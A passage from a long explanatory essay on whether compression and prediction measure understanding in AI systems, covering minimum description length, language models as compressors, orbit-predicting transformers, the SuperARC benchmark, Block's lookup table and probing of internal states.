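The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities, 9/64, and a wider interval takes fewer bits to specify. The ideal length is −log₂(9/64) = 2.83 bits, which is the total surprisal of the three days. Arithmetic coding adds at most two bits, however long the message, so the overhead is negligible for a book. Training a language model minimises the average surprisal per token. A model with a lower training loss on some text therefore compresses that text into fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out.

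A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. With gzip, for example, one tries each possible continuation and halves its probability for every extra bit it adds to the compressed file. A continuation that adds three more bits than another therefore gets one-eighth the probability. In this sense, according to *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026), every lossless compressor contains an implicit probabilistic model of its source.

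Delétang and colleagues tested several language models as compressors on three datasets of one gigabyte each. Llama 2 7B reduced Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size, while gzip reduced it to 32.3%. Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% and recorded speech to 16.4%. At best, PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%.

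These percentages leave out the length of the model. Llama 2's seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and when Delétang and colleagues count them, the compressed Wikipedia text grows to 1,409% of its original size. A network with 3.2 million parameters, trained on the first tenth of the same text, reached 17.7% with its parameters included. If the two-part code measures understanding, the smaller network understands Wikipedia far better than Llama 2 does on this dataset.

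More data would reverse that verdict, as it did for the falling ball. Llama 2 saves about 81 megabytes more per gigabyte than the tiny network, so at that rate it would make up for its size after roughly 170 gigabytes of similar text. The verdict also depends on how the model is encoded. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver both train the network from scratch as the data arrive, so the code needs to include the training program but not the parameters. The same network can therefore have a short L(M) or one of 14 gigabytes, and anyone who claims that a network understands by compressing has to specify which they mean.

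The theorem that prediction and compression are equivalent doesn't settle Sutskever's claim about understanding. Suppose his detective novel is 100,000 tokens long and has eight equally likely suspects. At the 3.69 bits per token that Zhong and colleagues estimated for stories, the whole novel takes about 369,000 bits. Working out the murderer saves 3 of them, less than one part in 100,000. Following the plot also saves bits on alibis and arguments, but modeling the author's style slightly better could easily save more. Sutskever's argument is strongest for a near-perfect predictor, which has to save those 3 bits too. For a less accurate model, the total doesn't show which bits it saved.

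### Designing a network to compress

Zhang and Liu (2025), in *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, accept that understanding is a form of compression and try to build a network based on this idea. They object that ordinary training minimises only prediction error, and argue that a network should also minimise the description length of the data.

Their design is a type of autoencoder, in which an encoder turns an input into a list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the input from that list. The encoder sets every number below a threshold to zero. Zhang and Liu call the set of positions that remain non-zero a "spiking pattern". To count bits, they ask how coarsely they can round the non-zero numbers before the rebuilt input changes by more than a fixed tolerance. For example, if a pattern has two non-zero numbers, and the tolerance allows one to be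 rounded to eight levels and the other to four, there are 32 possible combinations, and specifying one takes 5 bits.

Zhang and Liu argue that the network reaches its minimum description length when it uses as few patterns as possible, and that each pattern then represents one class of data. An explainable representation would emerge without anyone labelling the classes, and they equate this with understanding.

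The paper is purely theoretical, and it assumes rather than derives that the network will generalise to new data. Even if the theory is right, sorting data into classes is only a small part of understanding. A network could have one pattern for pendulums and another for springs and still represent nothing about how a pendulum's period depends on its length.

### Compression as a consequence

Queloz and Beckmann hold that to understand a domain is to have a mental model of it, an internal representation that preserves how things in the domain depend on one another. Such a model makes it possible to predict facts about the domain instead of storing them separately. They call the resulting compression the model's "shadow". In their view, understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, gives lower surprisal on new data and covers a wider range of cases. For example, understanding deepens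 from Brahe's tables of planetary positions to Kepler's three laws to Newton's theory of gravity.

They describe the aim of forming such a model as making this quantity small:

L(D_future|M) + λ L(M)

The weight λ sets how much a short model matters compared with accurate prediction. Because nobody has the future data, people use past data instead and risk mistaking chance patterns in it for regularities. With λ = 1 and past data, the formula is the two-part code.

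Queloz and Beckmann also explain why human understanding tends to be so compact. People have limited memories, and they also have to teach and show others that they can be trusted. They can do both by stating a few principles. A neural network doesn't have to do either, so it may predict accurately through a model far too complicated to state, which Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque" understanding.

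This explanation is hard to reconcile with their definition of depth. If theories are short mostly because people have to explain them, it is unclear why a longer theory with equally accurate predictions should count as shallower. Queloz and Beckmann partly answer this by arguing that shorter models are less likely to fit chance patterns in past data. But that makes brevity a sign that a model will predict new data well, which one can test directly.

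### The structure of what?

A stenographer could make Brahe's catalogue much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand. Kepler's laws also shorten the catalogue, but only the laws improve anyone's understanding of the planets. Queloz and Beckmann reply that both compressions exploit real structure, Kepler's laws in the motion of the planets and the shorthand in Brahe's notation.

They treat zip files the same way. A zip program looks for repeated strings and frequent symbols, so Delétang and colleagues could use one to generate new data, though the results were noisy. The program responds to patterns in the text without modelling what the text is about. Queloz and Beckmann therefore ask of any compression, "the structure of what?" For a language model, the answer might be the relations among words, the grammar of a language or the world the text describes.

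A single count of bits can't show whether a method has captured how the planets move or only how the record is written. Suppose Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions takes a million bits, and Kepler's laws and a shorthand for Brahe's notation each cut it to 300,000. Kepler's laws would also shorten a record of next year's positions written in a different notation. The shorthand wouldn't, though it would shorten a ledger of wool prices in Brahe's notation, which Kepler's laws can't do.

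Several counts together can therefore distinguish the two methods, but only after someone has chosen new planetary positions as the relevant test rather than wool prices, and in making that choice they have already specified the subject. Even then, comparing lengths couldn't show whether a system's equation is about springs or circuits, because the equation shortens records of both equally well.

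Queloz and Beckmann's third case comes from logic. In 1913, Henry Sheffer showed that a single connective, "not both", written ↑, can replace "and", "or", "not" and all the other connectives. Jean Nicod then reduced the axioms of propositional logic to a single formula. Using only ↑ shortens the list of basic symbols but makes ordinary statements longer. "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B" takes 12 letters and 11 strokes. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the sum L(M) + L(D|M) correctly shows that, for everyday reasoning, the longer statements outweigh the savings in symbols, though they count Sheffer's result as a real advance in understanding logic itself.

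The sum supports them only if nobody may use abbreviations. A logician can define "or" and "if and only if" in terms of the stroke once, in a few dozen symbols, and use the familiar connectives from then on. The two systems then need almost the same number of bits per line over a long enough body of reasoning. This is another case of the rule that changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. The usual connectives are better for everyday reasoning because people find them easier to work with, which description length doesn't measure.

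Freeborn also denies that compression is enough for understanding, but holds that it is necessary. On this account, a system that memorises achieves no genuine compression, because its description grows with the number of examples. The compression must also be of the right kind. An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them has found a short rule that works on its training pictures, but the rule detects the background rather than the cows.

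To exclude such cases, Freeborn proposes a robustness test. An experimenter changes features that should not matter, such as the background of the picture, and checks that the prediction stays roughly the same. Which features should not matter again depends on the subject, and Freeborn's "bridge principles" connect a system to its subject. In a classifier, these include the routine that turns a camera image into the network's input and the one that turns its output into a label. They must be in place before the system is used and run automatically, so that an observer can't invent them afterwards to explain a success. Freeborn thus answers "the structure of what?" by how the system connects to the world, without using the number of bits.

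### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits accurately also learns Newton's theory. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. The model had 109 million parameters and learned from 20 billion tokens, each representing one coordinate as one of 7,000 values. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

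In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities at one moment determine where a planet goes next. To test whether the network relied on these quantities, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of them. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and tested how each copy generalised to other orbits. A network that relied on Newton's quantities should give similar outputs for states with similar masses, positions and velocities. This network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

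They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when they applied it to a simple comparison method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. Queloz and Beckmann list patterned errors as a sign of understanding, because a flawed model should go wrong in consistent ways. By that standard, the five unrelated formulas are evidence against the network having understood gravity.

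Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on five solar systems. For each system, they gave the models ten of 450 force values and asked for the rest, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the models' training text.

How much this counts against the compression thesis depends on the version of the thesis. At two bytes per parameter, the orbit network takes up about 0.2 gigabytes, less than 1% of the roughly 32 gigabytes needed to list its training data coordinate by coordinate. Its predictions need little correction, so it almost certainly compresses the data even when its own size is included in the total. Compressing data well, even by the two-part code, is therefore not enough for Newtonian understanding. But Newton's laws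 and a few starting values per solar system would compress the same data much further. Someone who identifies understanding with the shortest description can reply that the network never came close to it, and that its training rewarded accurate predictions but not a short model.

A later experiment makes that reply harder to apply to prediction alone. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 values. The original network treated these like unrelated words and had to learn their order. They gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the networks could use.

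With only two past positions as input, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers explained 99.9% of the variation in the gravitational force. With 100 positions, weighted sums explained about 90% of that variation, but 99.8% of the variation in the dimensions of the planet's ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. In this experiment, the Keplerian network predicted more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise, even though Queloz and Beckmann rank Kepler's theory as shallower than Newton's.

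Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test of how a network learns new tasks, so their Newtonian network might not have passed it. Their simulations were also simpler. The sun's mass never varied, so the force depended only on the planet's position and the network never had to work out a mass. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that Kepler and Newton both had models that worked well on one task, but that Newton's ideas could "generalize to new tasks".

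One weakness of Vafa and colleagues' measure is that a low score doesn't mean a network has learned nothing useful about the underlying state. In their results for the board game Othello, a transformer trained on millions of games scored no better than an untrained one. Yet after both were fine-tuned, the first could tell which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the second.

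They also found a likely reason for the low scores. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Next-token prediction does little to reward a network for distinguishing boards that permit the same moves. This is also a problem for Sutskever's argument, since text may leave out differences in the world that matter for other purposes.

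### How much compression generalisation can explain

For the orbits, researchers knew the law behind the data but had no exact figure for how much a network that had learned the law should compress the data. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) calculated such a figure for an invented language in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. The language has 60 words, divided equally into six categories called A, B, C, D, E and U. Every sentence contains one word from each category, with A to E in that order and the U word first or last.

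A naive model that considers all 60 words equally likely at each of the six positions needs

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

per sentence. A model that has fully learned the grammar, but does not remember which sentences it has seen, needs 1 bit for the position of the U word and log₂ 10 bits for each of the six words:

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits

The difference, 14.51 bits, is the most compression that generalisation alone can account for. If a model compresses familiar sentences by more than this on average, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott attribute the excess to memory of particular examples.

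There are 100,000 possible sequences from A to E. The researchers trained three small transformers on half of them, each combined with every U word in both positions, giving one million sentences. They then tested the models on familiar sequences and held-out ones. Early in training, all three models compressed familiar and new sentences about equally well and moved towards the 14.51-bit limit. This goes against an earlier proposal that language models begin to generalise only after filling their capacity with memorised examples.

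The smallest model stayed near the limit. The two larger models went past it on familiar sentences and got worse on new ones, and the largest changed the most. By the end of training, the largest model compressed nearly every sampled familiar sentence more than the new sentences used for comparison.

The study does not say how far past the limit a model could go, but this can be calculated from its numbers. A model that had memorised all one million training sentences, and treated them as equally likely, would need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits per training sentence. That is only 1 bit less than a model with perfect knowledge of the grammar would need. The memorising model would need infinitely many bits for a new sentence, because it assigns zero probability to any sentence outside the training set.

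The memorised list would still give the shortest two-part code. Stating which half of the 100,000 sequences appeared in training takes about 100,000 bits, one yes or no for each sequence. The list then saves 1 bit on each of a million sentences, which is more than it takes to store because each memorised sequence appears in 20 of them. The shortest description of the training data therefore fails completely on new data, so counting the length of the model is not enough to rule out memorisation. When Freeborn says that a memorising system achieves no "genuine" compression, "genuine" has to mean compression that carries over to a fresh sample.

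Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott could calculate their limit only because they had written the grammar themselves. Nobody has a complete description of the process that produces English, so nobody can calculate the equivalent of the 20.93 bits for an English sentence. If a language model compresses a familiar sentence unusually well, it may have memorised the sentence or learned a regularity that no linguist has yet described.

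## Can behaviour alone show how much information a system has about its subject?

The compression measures require the probabilities that a model assigns to text, and often the model's size, but people who use commercial AI systems often see only the answers.

A system's answers can set a lower limit on how much information it has about its subject. Suppose someone asks a system each day whether it is raining in a town where it rains on half of all days, and the system answers correctly 90% of the time on both wet and dry days. Its answers then carry 0.531 bits of information about each day's weather. Because the answers come from the system's internal state, the data processing inequality implies that the state carries at least as much, unless the question gave the answer away. Wrong answers don't set an upper limit, because a system could track the weather perfectly but answer at random,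 and its answers would then carry no information about the weather.

This method works only if the subject is uncertain. Seven times eight is always 56, so the product has zero entropy and no answer carries Shannon information about it. Researchers who test for mathematical patterns therefore use program length instead.

### Scoring models on short programs

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Communications, presents a test of this kind. The group, led by Hector Zenil of King's College London, holds that a system has comprehended data at some level if it finds a short program that generates the data and can run that program forward to predict more.

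In one of the test's several tasks, models built to forecast time series predicted the next digit of binary sequences. The best, Lag-Llama, got 70% right on sequences with a simple pattern, while two others barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. In another task, ChatGPT wrote programs in seven languages to produce sequences of whole numbers. Most of its correct programs simply printed the sequence.

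The published ranking comes from a task with 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s, for which each model had to supply a formula. The researchers sort the answers into four kinds. For the sequence 0101010101, "print 0101010101" is a copy, and "put a 1 in positions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10" is a list of positions. "Repeat 01 five times" is a genuine formula. The fourth kind is a wrong answer. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

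where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of genuine formulas, position lists and copies. Each δ is an average measure of compression for that kind of answer. It comes from dividing the estimated complexity of the sequence by that of the answer and squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the function tanh. An answer exactly as complex as its sequence gets 0.762, and simpler answers get more.

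| Score | Models | Their answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.042 | ChatGPT-4.5 | All position lists |
| 0.034 | o1-Mini | 64% position lists, the rest wrong |
| 0.033 | Claude-3.7 | 81% position lists, the rest wrong |
| 0.033 | Claude-3.5 | 6% formulas, 14% position lists, the rest wrong |
| 0.012 | o1-Preview | 29% position lists, the rest wrong |
| 0.007–0.008 | Gemini, Cursor-Small, ChatGPT-4o-Mini, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek | All copies |
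| 0.004 | Llama-4-Scout | 1% formulas, the rest wrong |
| 0.001 | Grok-3 | 2% position lists, the rest wrong |
| 0.000 | ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude-Sonnet-4, Claude-Opus-4, Claude-4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro, Grok-4, Grok-4.1, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen-3, Meta, Mistral-Large-2405, Mistral-Large-3 | All wrong |

The researchers place AIXI and their own methods for estimating complexity above all the others, with a perfect score of 1.000. This is a reference point rather than a result, because AIXI is uncomputable and the scores are computed with those same estimation methods.

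ChatGPT-4.5 came first because the formula gives position lists ten times the weight of copies, not because it compressed the sequences. Its δ of 0.419 means that its answers were roughly 2.2 times as complex as the sequences, by the test's own measure. Gemini's copies had a δ of 0.762, and no language model had a higher δ for any kind of answer, so on average none of them shortened anything.

The 15 lowest-scoring models, which include most of the newest, did worse than they would have by simply copying the sequence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this as a decline in abstraction from one version to the next. But a model that tries to find a formula and fails scores lower than one that never tries. Copying is also a reasonable response to the programming task, since the prompt asks for code that produces the sequence and does not mention length. For a sequence without any pattern,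 a copy is about the shortest possible description, yet a correct copy scores at most 0.01.

The models did much better when the researchers included sequences of whole numbers. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised familiar sequences with their formulas, so they left these out of the ranking. Memorised answers are a problem for any test, but this exclusion also removed the sequences for which the models most often gave genuine formulas.

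### A ceiling without a floor

The complexities in the score are estimates because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but it can be approximated from above. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a procedure that runs every program up to about the length of the string for more and more steps, and records the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. The recorded length never increases, and it eventually reaches the true complexity. Nobody can tell in general when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might print the string later or might run forever.

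No procedure can approach the true value from below in the same way. If one could, a computer could run both procedures until they met and so compute the complexity exactly. Chaitin discovered a similar limit on proof in the 1970s. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) explains that a theory containing only true statements cannot prove that any string's complexity exceeds the theory's own by more than a constant.

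A compression test can confirm that a model succeeded, but it can't always show why a model failed. If a model finds a 50-bit program for a 1,000-bit sequence, anyone can run the program and check that it produces the sequence. If the model finds no short program, it may have missed one, or none may exist. A tester can rule out the second possibility by generating the sequences from short programs, though even shorter programs might exist.

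The score is also a ratio of two estimates, so it can err in either direction. Overestimating the complexity of the sequence makes the answer look like better compression than it is, while overestimating the complexity of the answer makes it look like worse compression.

To get these estimates, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues cut a sequence into blocks and add up the complexities of the blocks. They take those complexities from the coding theorem method, which runs huge numbers of very small programs and treats the strings they print most often as the simplest. Vitányi objects that the theorem behind this method holds only up to a constant, which he puts at well over 100 bits, while the method's complexity estimates are below about 20 bits. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), which presents the method to psychologists, also warns that for short strings the choice of reference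 machine can change which of two strings counts as more complex.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on block size, but reply that the estimates are most accurate for short sequences and that their conclusions rest on broad patterns rather than fine differences. The first reply is weak because Vitányi's constant matters most for short sequences. The second is stronger because a wrong formula scores zero however one measures complexity, so the uncomputability problem does not explain the 15 zeros.

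### Low scores and new theorems

King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) covered an earlier version of the test by Zenil's group. It quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, who took the results as a sign that language models "are not moving towards real intelligence".

According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), a 23-year-old amateur named Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old problem about sets of numbers, and the AI supplied the main idea. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that language models only produce or retrieve models for sequences found in their training data. That may explain how language models handle binary sequences, but it can't be a general account of what they do, because these proofs didn't previously exist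 to be retrieved.

Zenil told Nautilus that the systems behind the recent proofs are no longer language models alone, because their developers have connected them to symbolic tools that follow explicit rules. Zenil also conceded that the researchers who expected pattern matching and more data to be enough were "more right than I believed". An experiment could check whether the tools explain the proofs. If they do, and the test measures the ability behind the proofs, a system that proves new theorems should score well on the sequences with its tools and badly without them.

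Until someone runs that further test, the existing results show only that these models, when asked plainly for a formula, almost never gave a correct one for a short binary sequence except by copying the sequence or listing positions. The low scores do not measure how much the models know about patterns in numbers, let alone mathematics in general.

### Counting independent answers

In April 2026, Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposed a measure that also favours short programs but counts how many different answers they can give:

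I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs that system S can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs o and o′ are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other, so that K(o|o′) ≈ K(o) and K(o′|o) ≈ K(o′). C(S) is the number of bits needed to specify the whole system.

Choi says that a system knows a subject if N grows without limit as the questions get larger while C stays fixed. A table of all products of two one-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density, log₂ N / C, is log₂ 100 / 700, or roughly 0.01. A larger table has a lower density, because its size grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of answers. Long multiplication needs only the small table and perhaps 100 bits of rules for carrying. It can multiply about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so its density is about 6.6n/800, which grows without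 limit as n increases.

The measure depends on more than outputs, because C depends on what is inside the system. A circuit that adds two n-digit binary numbers needs more gates for longer numbers, so its density stays constant, and Choi says it computes without knowing. A short program that gives the same sums does know addition. Choi reserves "understanding" for the ability to build or change such a program, an ability the measure does not cover.

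The formula also leaves out correctness. In Choi's view, a system that gives endless independent wrong answers is a powerful but poorly calibrated generaliser, and whether an answer is correct depends on the subject.

Choi names two kinds of system that would count against the definition. A false positive is a system whose density grows without limit although nobody would call it intelligent. Choi argues that a pseudorandom number generator does not qualify, because each output determines the next. A truly random source technically qualifies, but Choi excludes it by appealing to correctness. A false negative is a system that everybody would call intelligent although its density falls towards zero. A lookup table that really knew its subject would be an example.

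One easier counterexample is a program that repeats whatever someone types. It is only a few bits long, and its outputs for different long random inputs are independent. By the formula alone, it has as much information about multiplication as a calculator does. Counting only correct answers excludes this case, but it requires an answer key, so the measure is no longer independent of the subject.

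A program that decides whether a number is prime poses the opposite problem. It may be short and always right, but it has only two outputs. Choi counts two independent outputs for a logic gate that returns 0 or 1. By the same rule, the prime tester's density is 1/C however large the numbers get, so it never counts as knowing which numbers are prime. If someone asked the program to judge long lists of numbers at once, the count of independent outputs would grow, but the density would then depend on how the numbers were grouped.

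### Could a table answer everything?

The lookup table example comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in intelligence. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length. It would pass any test of that length by looking up its answers.

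Choi replies that no such table could exist for an unbounded subject. There are infinitely many multiplication problems and every entry takes up some space, so a finite rulebook that answers them all has to calculate. The logic is sound, but it does not apply to any real test, because a tester asks a finite number of questions of finite length. People can't multiply numbers of unlimited length, and a language model accepts only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite.

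The better argument is about size. Choi considers a table with a reply for every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the problem round and calculates how long a conversation a table of a given size could sustain. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, speech carries 16.7 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. The longest conversation, in seconds, is then

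t = log₂(storage in bits) / 16.7

A table as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (an extremely small unit from physics), would last under 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times wider would add 0.6 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last 5.6 seconds. By the same formula, the 14 gigabytes of Llama 2 7B would last about two seconds.

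A machine that holds a long and unpredictable conversation is therefore not a complete table. This does not refute Block, whose claim was about what intelligence is, not about what anyone could build. The machine could also still be a partial table such as LOOK-UP, which does well when most of the questions are stored in it. Behaviour alone cannot rule out storage. We also need to know a limit on how much the machine can hold, and the questions must be ones its makers could not have foreseen.

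### What an optimal policy reveals

Even a table of actions can contain a definite amount of information about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves the exact amount for an idealised agent.

Suppose a robot is in a building with 100 rooms. In each room it can choose one of four commands, each of which sends it to other rooms with fixed probabilities. It earns a reward that depends on the room it is in. A policy lists one command for each room, and the optimal policy earns the most reward over time. If someone who knows nothing about where the commands lead is given the optimal policy, how much do they learn about the building?

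For n states and m actions, the answer is

I(X;Π) = n log₂ m

where X is the environment and Π the optimal policy. For the robot, this comes to 200 bits.

The proof uses a symmetry between policies. There are mⁿ possible policies, or 4¹⁰⁰ for the robot. Harwood and colleagues show that almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and that every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. The shares are equal because swapping the effects of two commands in a room turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an equally likely one where another is. Learning the optimal policy therefore cuts the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

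The theorem holds for any reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. Under minor conditions, it covers rewards summed over a fixed period, discounted over time or averaged over the long run. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, has no memory and never acts at random. Every possible set of transition probabilities must be equally likely beforehand, or at least the action labels must be interchangeable. A real building breaks that assumption, because "go north" does much the same thing in every room. Harwood and colleagues leave agents that are good but not optimal for future work.

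A full description of the building would need 39,600 separate probabilities, so the policy's two hundred bits amount to about one two-hundredth of a bit for each. The policy gives the best command in each room, but not where the other three commands lead or how much worse they are. The robot could do its task perfectly and still be unable to predict what would have happened if it had turned left. Harwood and colleagues describe an earlier theorem showing that one can reconstruct an approximate model of the world from the choices of an agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals. Success at many goals is thus much better evidence of a world model than success at one.

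The 200 bits also describe how policies relate to possible worlds, not what a single robot contains. Suppose a robot has the fixed rule "always use the first command" and happens to be in a building where that is optimal. Someone who learns that the rule is optimal there gains 200 bits about the building, even though the rule is very short and would have been the same anywhere. To conclude that an agent carries information about its world, we need evidence that it would have acted differently in a different world.

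### Asking enough questions

*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) defines understanding by how well a system answers questions, without measuring information. It treats a subject as a set of questions, with a probability for each question and a score from 0 to 1 for each answer. A system understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer (one that scores 0). The score for "I don't know" depends on the question, since it can be a ridiculous answer to "what is 1 + 1?" but a good one to an open research problem.

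Testers can't ask every question, so they draw questions at random and calculate how confident they can be in the result. If a system gives ridiculous answers at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. After 1,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, and after 10,000 that it is below 0.03%. About 1,000 questions are often enough to establish the average score, and about 10,000 to rule out all but very rare absurdities. If experts grade the answers at $10 each, the larger test costs $100,000.

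Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that the language models of the time passed their test only in narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries. Their method also applies to later models. Its results would be easier to interpret than a score for binary sequences, because they concern a subject that someone has specified.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system calculates its answers or retrieves them from storage. LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION scores 76%, so both would pass a test with a pass mark of 70%, and LOOK-UP could avoid ridiculous answers by reporting when a time is missing from its table. The statistical guarantee covers only the mix of questions the tester chose, so the test can't distinguish the two systems unless that mix includes many times that aren't in the table.

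Explanations can reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. Suppose half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the system states a correct procedure for multiplying. The tester can give it credit for all the multiplication questions and ask only about literature. Each literature question then reduces the uncertainty about the average grade as much as four questions from the original mixture. A procedure that covers many questions is effectively a short program, so this test also rewards compression, but without requiring the tester to estimate complexity.

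The explanation reduces the number of questions a tester needs to ask only if the system really used the procedure it gave and would use it reliably on every multiplication question. Leyton-Brown and Shoham state both assumptions. A tester could check them by asking more multiplication questions, but those are the questions the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

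## How much can be read off from a model's internal states?

Researchers who can see a model's internal states can study them directly instead of relying on its answers. One way is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from those states. The decoders that recovered sentences from language models were probes that predicted the text itself. Most probes predict something that isn't written in the text, such as each word's part of speech.

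Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran a typical experiment on ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads text in both directions. They took sentences in which every word had one of 45 part-of-speech labels, fed them through ELMo, and saved its internal state for each word. Without changing ELMo, they trained a probe on about 40,000 sentences to predict each word's label from its state, then tested it on other sentences. A linear probe, built like the linear decoders that recovered sentences, labeled 97.2% of the words correctly.

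### Is the knowledge in the states or in the probe?

That score doesn't prove that ELMo represents parts of speech. ELMo's state for a word also identifies the word, so a probe could memorise from the training sentences that "dog" is a noun. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. The probe has to memorise these labels word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

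The linear probe got 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. A probe with ten hidden units still got 97.2% on the real task, but its control score was lower, at 80.6%.

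Linear probes on ELMo were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probes relied on it there.

Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. But memorising is part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words one at a time. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74% on a control task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by that standard, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption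 that success on random labels must come from the probe rather than the model's states.

### Probing as mutual information

For Pimentel and colleagues, there is no real choice between finding knowledge and learning the task. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a state R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

A probe q assigns a probability to each possible label. Its average surprisal at the correct labels is its cross-entropy, H_q(T|R). This equals the true conditional entropy plus a penalty for wrong probabilities, which mathematicians call the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

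H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

The penalty is never negative, so every probe gives a lower bound:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

In the rainy town, a probe that treats the 90% reliable state as 99% reliable has a cross-entropy of 0.677 bits, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.677 = 0.323 bits on the information. A probe that uses the correct 90% gives the full 0.531 bits. Given enough test data, no probe can overestimate the information, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate, however complicated that probe is. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the strongest probe available, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple.

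Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend the original distinction in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They argue that a low cross-entropy can come either from an informative state or from a probe that has learned the task well. This matters when comparing two states. The noisy copy of the rain state carried only 0.320 bits about the weather, so a perfect probe of the copy has a cross-entropy of 0.680 bits. The overconfident probe had almost the same cross-entropy, 0.677 bits, on the original state, which carries two-thirds more information. For a single state, however, Pimentel and colleagues are right. If a state carries no information about the weather, even a perfect probe can't get below 1 bit.

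### BERT against a list of words

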